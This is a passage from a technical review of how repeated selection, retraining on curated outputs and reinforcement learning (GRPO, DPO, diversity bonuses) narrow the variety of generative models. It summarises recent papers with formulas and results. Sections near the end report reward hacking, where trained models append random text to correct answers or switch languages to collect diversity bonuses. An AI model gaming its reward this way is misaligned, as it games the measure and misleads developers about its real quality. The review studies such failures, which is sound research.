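A limit in the other direction requires more real data. Selection makes an output at most K times as likely. If the current model makes no output more than M times as likely as the fixed source does, the next model's ratio is therefore at most α + (1 − α)KM. The ratio stays below M in every later round if

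M = α / [1 − (1 − α)K],

which is a positive number only if α exceeds (K − 1)/K. The KL divergence from the fixed source then never exceeds log M. With two candidates per choice, more than half of the data must be real, and a share of two thirds limits the divergence to 0.69 nats. With Midjourney's four images, more than three quarters must be real. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, if the loop starts from the fixed source, the average of exp r stays above its starting value. The mixture can therefore improve the score while limiting how far the model moves.

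Zhao, Fu and Pham add that, above the same threshold, the loop settles on the same distribution wherever it starts. Small errors in the reward then have limited effects. With two candidates and 75% real data, changing every score by up to 0.1 moves at most 2.5% of the probability. With very many candidates, any positive share of real data is enough for the loop to settle on one distribution, provided the original model gives some probability to the top-scoring outputs.

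None of these guarantees covers true quality. Suppose half of the training data in the earlier example comes from the original model in every round. The loop settles at about 28% vague answers, 30% careful answers and 42% answers with an invented quotation. The effective number is 2.95, almost the maximum of 3, but true reward is 0.30, below its starting value of 0.40. With 90% real data, true reward ends at 0.40. Training for one round without any real data and then stopping would have given 0.47. Real data protects variety in this example, but deciding when to stop still requires a measure of true quality.

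On CIFAR-10, real data stabilised the class shares, as expected. When Ferbach and colleagues used two thirds real images with the confidence reward, the shares stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off. Wei and colleagues found that with 90% real images, the shares stayed close to equal whether the user initially preferred planes or cats.

The theory of changing preferences doesn't explain that second result. At the preference strength used in the experiment, Wei and colleagues' theorem guarantees a single stable outcome only if selected outputs make up less than about one in ten billion training examples, but the experiment used one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof that training is stable with realistic proportions of selected outputs.

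The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues set a target share of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and assumed that photographs of these cost 25 to 30 times as much as photographs of planes. When half of the training data was real and spread evenly over the ten classes, all four shares ended below the target, at a cost of 41,000 units per round. With 80% real data, all four met the target, at a cost of 65,600. A mixture designed to favour these four classes met it with only 33% real data, at a cost of about 44,000. This method requires knowing in advance which classes need protection, just as evolutionary search with a grid requires choosing the cells in advance.

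### Choosing between two rewards at random

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, keep several kinds of output without adding real data. Before each choice, their loop picks one of two rewards at random, using reward 1 with probability q and reward 2 otherwise. With many candidates, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) { q exp r₁(x)/Eₜ[exp r₁] + (1 − q) exp r₂(x)/Eₜ[exp r₂] }.

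Suppose reward 1 strongly favours photographs and reward 2 strongly favours paintings. If photographs become rare, the average of exp r₁ falls, and dividing by this smaller average increases the multiplier for the remaining photographs, so their share recovers. In the extreme case, selection by reward 1 always yields a photograph if the candidates include one. Photographs then make up a share q of the next training set, however rare they were before.

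Adding the two scores would remove this protection, because the sum is a single reward and the loop would end with whichever outputs had the highest total.

The protection weakens if each reward also gives fairly high scores to what the other one favours, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. They count an output as favoured by a reward if its score is within ε of that reward's maximum, and they assume that no output is favoured by both. Among the outputs that reward 2 favours, r₁ must be at most its maximum minus Δ₁ plus ε, and Δ₂ has the same meaning with the rewards exchanged. The leakage factors are

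κ₁ = exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)) and κ₂ = exp(−(Δ₂ − 2ε)).

If κ₁ < q < 1 − κ₂ and everything outside the two favoured regions dies out, the long-run share of reward 1's region stays between

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂).

With q = 0.5, gaps of 3 and a negligible ε, the share ends up between 47% and 53%. As the gaps grow, the two limits approach q.

For unequal preferences, the outcome can be calculated exactly if scores are constant within each region and both gaps equal Δ. With κ = exp(−Δ), the final share of reward 1's region is

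[q(1 + κ) − κ]/(1 − κ),

or zero if that is negative. When reward 1 makes 30% of the choices, its region keeps 28% of the outputs at a gap of 3, 24% at a gap of 2 and only 7% at a gap of 1. Below a gap of about 0.85 it disappears. At that gap, each reward picks its own favourite in 70% of direct comparisons, so a minority with a mild preference can lose everything even though it makes nearly a third of the choices.

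Falahati and colleagues also describe the limit as a fair compromise. When leakage vanishes, the mixture maximises

(gain for preference 1)^q × (gain for preference 2)^(1−q),

where each gain is measured from the average reward that preference would get if only the other one's region survived. This is a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing benefits between two parties. But the weights are the frequencies with which the loop uses each reward, and someone has to choose those. The result shows that the loop respects the chosen weights, not that the weights are fair.

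### Tests with several rewards

The main image test ran for 25 rounds on CIFAR-10 and used learned classifier scores as rewards, each favouring a different class. The effective numbers of classes in the table come from the published entropies. A lower FID means a closer match to the full set of real photographs.

| Rewards | Effective number of classes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 | 83.2 |
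| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, used equally | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, used equally | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Five, used equally | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Using several rewards equally often preserved more classes than using one, but the results don't match the theory's numerical predictions. With well-separated rewards used 30% and 70% of the time, the theory predicts an effective number of 1.8, but the model ended with 1.0. With two equally used rewards, it predicts 2, but the model still had 3 after 25 rounds. The results support the general claim that alternating rewards slows collapse more strongly than the claim that each region keeps a share equal to how often its reward is used.

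Falahati and colleagues repeated the test with three reward models that other developers had trained to predict people's image preferences. FID ended at about 60 to 72 with a single reward, 52 to 58 with two and 44 with all three. A reward's scores stayed spread out mainly when that reward was used in the selection. For instance, a mixture that left out the aesthetic score narrowed that score's spread about as much as a single reward did.

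They also trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, with two exact rewards that each preferred a different text length. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the output lengths stayed over 20 rounds. The experiment did not measure variety in subject or style.

A more realistic test used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds of 500 answers each. A learned reward scored helpfulness and a learned classifier scored safety. Selecting for either quality alone made the other worse, while alternating between them kept both competitive. The share of distinct word pairs was about 0.60 with alternation and 0.47 to 0.49 without it. With alternation, the model also stayed better at predicting ordinary text it had not been trained on. However, the helpfulness and safety scores came from the same evaluators that selected the answers, so errors in those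 evaluators could have inflated the scores. An answer can also be both helpful and safe, so this test doesn't have the two separate regions that the theorem assumes.

### When both rewards share an error

The theorem also assumes that every output outside the two favoured regions loses probability in every round. This assumption fails if both rewards give fairly high scores to the same third kind of output.

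Suppose one reward scores photographs 3 and paintings 0, the other does the reverse, and the loop uses them equally often. Both rewards give 2.5 to images with a fake signature, which are worthless. Although neither reward ranks the signed images first, their share grows in every round until they replace everything else, because exp(2.5) is 12.2, while the average of exp r over an equal mix of photographs and paintings is only 10.5 under either reward. If the signed images scored 2.3 instead, they would die out, because exp(2.3) is about 10.0, which is below that average.

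Falahati and colleagues treat this third kind of output as a compromise that the analysis should include as another favoured region. That is reasonable when the output satisfies both preferences, but the mathematics is the same when both rewards overrate it by mistake. Reward models trained on similar judgments often share errors, so alternating between them can preserve differences in taste while spreading a flaw that both reward.

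### Varied curators who share one reward

Zhao, Fu and Pham also study people with different tastes, but in their model the differences don't prevent collapse. They start from a single reward and add a random personal deviation, e, to each candidate's score. With many candidates, the loop behaves as if every output had the fixed weight

Q(x) = exp r(x) · E[exp e(x)],

and without real data it converges to the outputs with the highest Q.

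If people's deviations from the shared reward follow the same distribution for every output, they cancel and the shared reward decides the outcome. If people disagree more about some outputs than others, averaging over the crowd in this way gives those outputs an advantage. For normally distributed deviations with standard deviation σ, the advantage is σ²/2 points, so an output with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 beats one that everyone scores at 1.

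The two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions about who judges each set of candidates. Falahati and colleagues apply one reward to the whole set. Zhao, Fu and Pham draw a separate deviation for every candidate, as if a different person had scored each one.

Suppose 51% of people score arch bridges 3 and suspension bridges 0, and the other 49% do the reverse. If one person judges each whole set, the loop settles at about 51% arch bridges. If a different person scores each candidate, arch bridges have a Q about 3.7% higher than suspension bridges and grow from half the output to 97% after 100 rounds. A developer who wants to preserve both tastes should therefore let each rater choose from a complete set rather than pooling scores before choosing.

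### Exact retraining and real training

All these results assume that the new model reproduces the distribution of selected outputs exactly. Real training can be much slower. In the plane experiment by Wei and colleagues, exact retraining would have raised the share of planes from 10% to about 94% in one round and above 99.9% in two, at least for images that the classifier recognised with certainty. The actual model had passed 95% by round 20 but still drew some other classes. Each round had only 1,000 training steps, which may not have been enough for the model to fit the selected images fully. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a real model will need.

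Imperfect fitting can also remove kinds of output that the theory predicts will survive. A model with limited capacity may blend two groups or drop the smaller one. In a test with points on a plane, Falahati and colleagues used a generator that could represent only one cluster for the first nine rounds and two after that. Two clusters survived, as their theory predicted, but the researchers had set the model to fit two clusters.

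Training on a finite sample can also remove kinds of output by chance. If a kind makes up 0.1% of the selected distribution, a training set of 2,500 examples has an 8% chance of containing none of it. The shares of equally scored kinds can also drift at random, as in an evolving population, but this is slow. If two such kinds start out equally common, losing one by chance alone would take about 3,500 rounds on average with 2,500 examples per round. In the image test, the less favoured class vanished within 25 rounds, which random sampling is unlikely to explain. A systematic error in training or selection is a more plausible cause.

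For language models, Zhao, Fu and Pham note that the analysis applies separately to each prompt. But a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on selected answers to one question can change its answers to others. If the selected answers to many questions use bullet points, the model may also start using them where the reward doesn't favour them. Methods that update the weights directly from rewards (see "Reinforcement learning as repeated selection") share this problem.

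The learned reward may also become less accurate as the loop continues, because it is often less reliable on outputs unlike its training data and the loop produces more of these. Updating the reward with new human judgments between rounds could correct some of the errors. But the formulas give each output a fixed score, so the simple equivalence with a KL penalty of 1/t would no longer hold if the reward changed. The equivalence also doesn't cover several models that train on one another's outputs, a case that *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines.

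## Reinforcement learning as repeated selection

The retraining loop collects winning outputs and fits a new model to them. Reinforcement learning instead scores a small group of outputs, immediately adjusts the model's weights, and draws the next group from the adjusted model. A single run makes hundreds of these small selections, and each one changes the candidates for the next.

### How scores become probabilities

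A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group of outputs from the current model.
2. Score each output.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights to make outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

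Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones have −0.58. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

Training lowers the probability of wrong answers, but it can also reduce the variety of correct ones. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a continuous flow in which the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in their advantages. Two correct answers have equal advantages, so under GRPO their ratio stays fixed, as it does in exact retraining. But each actual step uses a small random sample, and nothing corrects the resulting changes in the ratio, so the shares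 drift until one answer or a few have replaced the rest.

The fixed ratio also depends on an idealised update. Ordinary gradient training raises a correct answer's probability each time the model draws it, so common answers are reinforced more often. In a toy model with one adjustable number per answer, suppose two correct answers start at 40% and 10%, and a wrong one at 50%. When exact gradient training reaches 99% accuracy, the two correct answers are at about 96% and 3%, whereas a fixed ratio would put them at 79% and 20%. Real models share weights between answers, so neither calculation describes them exactly.

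The theory fits the evidence less well for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that DPO evens out the probabilities of good answers. In the fictional-people experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, every valid output had the same reward, but online DPO cut the average number of different names, cities and occupations from 24% of valid outputs to 9%.

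### What a KL penalty preserves

In the same continuous picture, a KL penalty of weight β changes how the ratio between outputs a and b moves. With q for the probabilities under the reference model, usually the model before training, and r for the rewards, it follows

d/dt log(pₐ/p_b) = (rₐ − r_b) − β[log(pₐ/p_b) − log(qₐ/q_b)].

The first term is selection. The second pulls the ratio back towards its value in the reference model. They balance when

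pₐ/p_b = (qₐ/q_b) · exp((rₐ − r_b)/β).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio returns to its original value. The earlier generator produced 60% arch, 20% suspension and 20% girder bridges. If the reward is 1 for arch and suspension bridges and 0 for girder bridges, training settles at 73%, 24% and 3% with β = 0.5, and at 75%, 25% and almost nothing with β = 0.1. Arch bridges stay three times as common as suspension bridges in both cases, because the penalty corrects random drift but also preserves the generator's original imbalance between the two.

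The KL penalty does little to stop small differences in score from reducing diversity. If suspension bridges score 0.1 lower, the ratio settles at 3.7 to 1 for β = 0.5, 8.2 to 1 for β = 0.1, and about 66,000 to 1 for β = 0.01. A larger β would preserve more diversity, but as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, it also keeps the model close to the reference model, which follows people's preferences less well.

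An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely, pulls equally good outputs towards equal probability, but it also spreads probability over wrong outputs. With a bonus of weight 0.1 and no other penalty, each wrong output ends up about 22,000 times less likely than a correct one. If wrong outputs outnumber correct ones by a million to one, the model is then wrong about 98% of the time.

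### Overtraining on solved problems

Mathematics problems with known answers are a useful comparison because a program can check each final answer, so the reward is nearly always right. Any loss of diversity must then come from selection and training rather than from errors in the reward.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the mathematics language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems. They drew eight attempts per problem and went through the set 20 times. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on new problems from the same collection levelled off at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the chance of success in one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, while pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts,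 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. A problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so raising the success rate can barely improve that measure. The update still concentrates probability on the solutions the model happened to sample. Over the course of training, problems with seven or eight correct attempts rose from 16% to 64% of the total.

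The argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts doesn't show that the true success rate is one in eight. A problem that the model solves 0.5% of the time has a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72%, which leaves room for improvement even after a lucky success.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that trained only on problems with a given number of correct attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on both harder benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and by more as the number of successes rose. The problems with no successes had no correct answers to reinforce, so the gain came entirely from making the sampled wrong answers less likely. Standard GRPO would have skipped these problems because all their attempts have zero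 advantage.

The researchers also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new ability, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training.

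Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@16. With eight attempts, it gives weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 to problems with zero, one, two and three successes, and drops problems with four or more. The table compares it with simpler changes. All the trained versions use a method that gives successes less weight than failures.

| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts | MinervaMath, 1 attempt | MinervaMath, 256 attempts |
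|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 20 passes, skipping problems with six or more successes | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Boundary gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

At 256 attempts, gating avoided the loss but hardly improved on the original model. It also lowered single-attempt accuracy by between one and two points. Stopping early recovered much of the loss with a quarter of the training. The results cover one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

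### Lost variety on unsolved questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model's answers lose variety during training even on questions it has not solved. A group with no correct answers has no effect on the weights, so this loss must come from training on other questions. For each training question, they counted the distinct final answers that a Llama model and a Qwen model gave over a whole GRPO run, and compared the total with the same number of samples from the untrained model.

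The trained models solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer than plain sampling did. On questions they had not yet solved, they had also tried fewer different answers. Correctness provided no signal on those questions, and the KL penalty pulled the models back towards their original behaviour, so the narrowing must have spread from solved questions through the shared weights. The comparison is imperfect because training and sampling may have left different questions unsolved.

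Given this finding, narrowing is more harmful than the overtraining account alone suggests. Repeating one method on solved problems wastes effort, and trying fewer different answers on unsolved problems makes the model less likely to ever find a solution that training can reinforce.

Song and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for rarely tried answers, equal to √(1/N) for an answer the model has given N times. Counting is practical because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus helped during training but did not consistently help on new questions, perhaps because the model kept returning to wrong answers it had already tried. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus turns it into a penalty once an answer has appeared more than four times, and improved test results for both models. Another version penalises repeated answers within the current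 group, and is better suited to keeping the trained model's outputs varied.

### A question-writer that narrows in one round

Training can reduce diversity even faster when a model also writes its own problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which one language model writes mathematics questions and another tries to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times. The question-writer's reward is highest when half of the answers agree with the most common one, and zero when agreement is below 30% or above 70%. This reward is not learned or checked against correct answers, and it can't distinguish a hard question from an ill-posed one.

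Nearly all of the question-writer's functional collapse (the loss of questions that could still teach the solver something) happened between the first and second of five rounds. The solver's average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones, well past the upper limit of 0.7. The effective number of question types fell and stayed low, but a standard measure of shared wording hardly changed throughout. The system already penalised questions with similar wording, and this evidently did not prevent the collapse. A developer who waited for repetitive wording before intervening would have acted too late, if at all.

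Dineen and colleagues banned a random 15% or 25% of the question-writer's vocabulary, redrawn for each batch, to prevent it from reusing fixed phrases. With the larger models, the 25% ban raised the solver's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.8%. With the smaller models, the 25% ban lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 36.5%, while a 15% ban raised it to 39.3%. The larger models' gain also held in a stricter test, where a fresh model trained only on questions whose answers an outside model had confirmed averaged 41.3% with the more varied questions and 38.2% with the ordinary ones.

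### Narrowing under a learned reward

With a learned reward, the same concentration can also favour answers that the reward mistakenly scores highly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, scoring its answers with a learned reward. The average number of distinct answers to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The share of distinct four-word runs fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so the answers lost most of their variety in content while their wording stayed varied.

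This is strong evidence of narrowing but not of reward hacking, because quality improved by one measure as variety fell. With GPT-4o as the judge, which was not used in the training, the trained model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model rose from 32% to 49%.

Dividing by the standard deviation is particularly risky with a learned reward because it can amplify small scoring errors. If eight answers are equally good and their learned scores differ only by errors of 0.01, the division makes those errors as influential as real differences of several points. Li and colleagues found that removing the division raised the win rate to 53% and slightly increased the number of distinct answers, to 2.28. With exact binary rewards, removing it made little difference.

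Image training gives clearer evidence that loss of diversity and reward hacking can occur together. *GARDO* describes image generators whose scores from the learned reward keep rising while their images get worse and less varied.

### Choosing rare examples for training

The remedies change different things, but each needs its own measure of variety, which training can exploit just as it exploits a quality score.

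| What the method changes | How it recognises variety | Quality score in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training pairs | Rare words or improbable outputs | Program or learned reward |
| Reward, multiplied by diversity | Learned classifier of meaning | Learned reward or answer key |
| Reward, with diversity added | Determinant of embeddings | Learned reward |
| Weights on parts of the reward | Different strengths | Mostly programs and answer keys |
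| Prompt, with numbered roles | Distance between embeddings | Learned reward |
| KL penalty, for uncertain images only | Difference from other images | Learned reward |

Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps DPO's training formula but changes which outputs are paired as examples. DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring output with the lowest. The new method forms one group of outputs whose scores lie within a chosen percentage of the top of the range, and another group equally close to the bottom. It then uses the rarest output in the top group as the preferred example and the most common output in the bottom group as the rejected one.

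In one task, the model generated fictional people, and a program checked only the format. The number of different attributes averaged 54% of the number of valid outputs, compared with 24% for the original model and 9% for online DPO. In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a learned reward scored the lists. With a 30% threshold, the lists were 75% more varied than DPO's and scored 6% lower. Widening the threshold increased variety and lowered the score.

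The second experiment couldn't reveal reward hacking because it used the same learned reward to choose the training pairs and to measure the final quality. In some cases, the method may be more prone to reward hacking than ordinary DPO. Suppose an output with a rare flaw gets a high score but not the highest. Ordinary DPO would use the top-scoring output instead, but a rule that prefers the rarest acceptable output would select the flawed one.

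### Rewarding diversity directly

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, changes the reward itself. It trains a classifier on human judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity. If seven answers in a group of eight are equivalent, each of the seven gets a seventh of its quality score, and the eighth gets its full score.

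| Training for the 8B model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 49% | 2.08 |
| Quality × distinct four-word runs | 54% | 3.59 |
| Quality + diversity of meaning | 53% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity of meaning | 55% | 5.49 |

Multiplying and adding did about equally well. Much of the gain in variety came from dropping the division by the standard deviation, which DARLING also does. With the division, it produced only 3.35 distinct answers. On competition mathematics, a version of DARLING with a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. Those scores came from answer keys, so the gains don't depend on a learned measure of quality.

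Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues instead add a bonus based on the determinant of the answers' similarity matrix, with the identity matrix added as before. Each answer's bonus is the logarithm of the factor by which this determinant grows when the answer joins the group. Each of four identical answers gets 0.22, while each of four answers with unrelated embeddings gets 0.69. On general instructions, the learned reward for a single response rose from 5.65 with standard training to 5.92 with the bonus, and all the reported diversity measures also rose. On school mathematics, the bonus raised the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, but an existing method with an entropy bonus reached 92.6%.

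As noted earlier, this method taught a model to add random text after correct answers when a program checked only the answer. The extra text could not lower the reward, but it moved the embeddings apart and earned the diversity bonus.

Multiplying the two scores would not have closed this loophole. A wrong answer would score zero however unusual it was, but a correct answer with random text added would still get full marks for quality and a higher score for diversity. Li and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking when they multiplied correctness by the number of new four-word sequences. The model switched to other languages or commented on how difficult the problem was, and its accuracy ended at 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%.

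The bonus for rare final answers doesn't reward padding, because extra text doesn't change the answer. But a model could still earn the bonus by reasoning as before and stating a new number at the end. Song and colleagues therefore exclude the final answer from the weight update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

Even without loopholes, the diversity bonus can be too large. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose penalising similarity only among correct answers. In their model, if the penalty on a correct answer reaches the value of being correct, that answer becomes no more likely than a wrong one.

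### Training for different trade-offs

Some rewards have several parts, such as the separate tests for a program. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses these parts to define which differences between answers matter. The model gives three answers in a single response, so each answer can take the earlier ones into account. The method draws many random sets of weights for the parts, finds the best of the three answers under each set, and uses the average of those best scores as the reward for the whole response.

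Suppose a reward has two parts, and one answer scores 1 and 0, another 0 and 1, and a compromise 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the compromise scores highest, at 0.6 against 0.5 for each of the others, so ordinary training would produce only the compromise. Now suppose the weights are random and a set of answers is scored by its best answer, averaged over the weights. Two copies of the compromise score 0.6, the same as one copy, while the other two answers together score 0.75. A set with all three scores 0.76.

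The table shows the average best score among 30 candidates, scored with the fixed weights that GRPO was trained on. "Best-of-k training" directly rewards the best candidate in a group under those weights.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Best-of-k training | Vector Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with conflicting goals | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| Questions across several documents | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
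| Chains of linked facts | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| Use of software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The method beat GRPO on all four tasks, but it beat best-of-k training only slightly on three and not at all on the fourth. In the maze, the untrained model did better than any trained one when given 30 attempts, because variety across attempts helped more than greater skill at each one. With only three attempts, the trained model scored 0.512 and the untrained model 0.341.

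In a separate test on programming problems, the GRPO model solved more than the vector-trained model on the first attempt but fell behind as attempts increased. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then used both models in an evolutionary search on 32 problems that neither had solved in 30 attempts. The search with the vector-trained model kept finding solutions over 200 rounds, while the search with the GRPO model soon stopped finding them. Training a model to produce varied outputs can therefore supply the diversity that the evolutionary searches described earlier often lacked.

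The method needs reward components that rank answers differently. On a test with five learned scores that mostly rose and fell together, it did no better than ordinary training. Separate learned scores also bring the risk already described for Pareto selection. An answer that exploits one score wins whenever the random weights favour that score, and training then preserves the exploit as one of the model's specialised strategies.

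### Separate modes and gated penalties

All these methods change how the model answers every prompt, including those where variety is useless. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) ties variety to an optional instruction. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six numbered roles. An answer earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the nearest of the other five, so one outlier can't make up for five near-copies. Without a role number, the model is meant to behave normally.

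A gate restricts the diversity reward to answers of adequate quality. For each prompt, the original model first writes five answers, and a learned reward scores them. The threshold is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score),

where α is a fixed setting. If the five scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and α is 0.5, an answer needs at least 2 to earn anything for diversity. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, a change of language and mention of the role number, which are all easy ways to look different.

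Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points over the original model. On open-ended prompts, the new method scored 0.482 on a measure of embedding distance, compared with 0.274 for Diverse Preference Optimization. This comparison favours the new method because it trained on a similar measure. The gate also relies on the learned reward, so an answer with a mistakenly high reward passes the gate and can earn the diversity reward too.

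*GARDO* applies the KL penalty only to images whose scores are highly uncertain, because an ordinary penalty holds back every image that departs from the reference model, including better ones. It also gives extra reward to high-scoring images that differ from the others. If a score is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, *GARDO* doesn't apply the penalty.

It also replaces the reference model from time to time with the current one, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold training back. This weakens the protection because the changes from each stage add up, as in the retraining loop. If training under a uniform penalty of β reached its optimum before each replacement, five stages would allow as much movement from the original model as a single stage with a penalty of β/5. Gating changes the exact result, but a fault that the reward model confidently scores highly would still gain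 probability at every stage.
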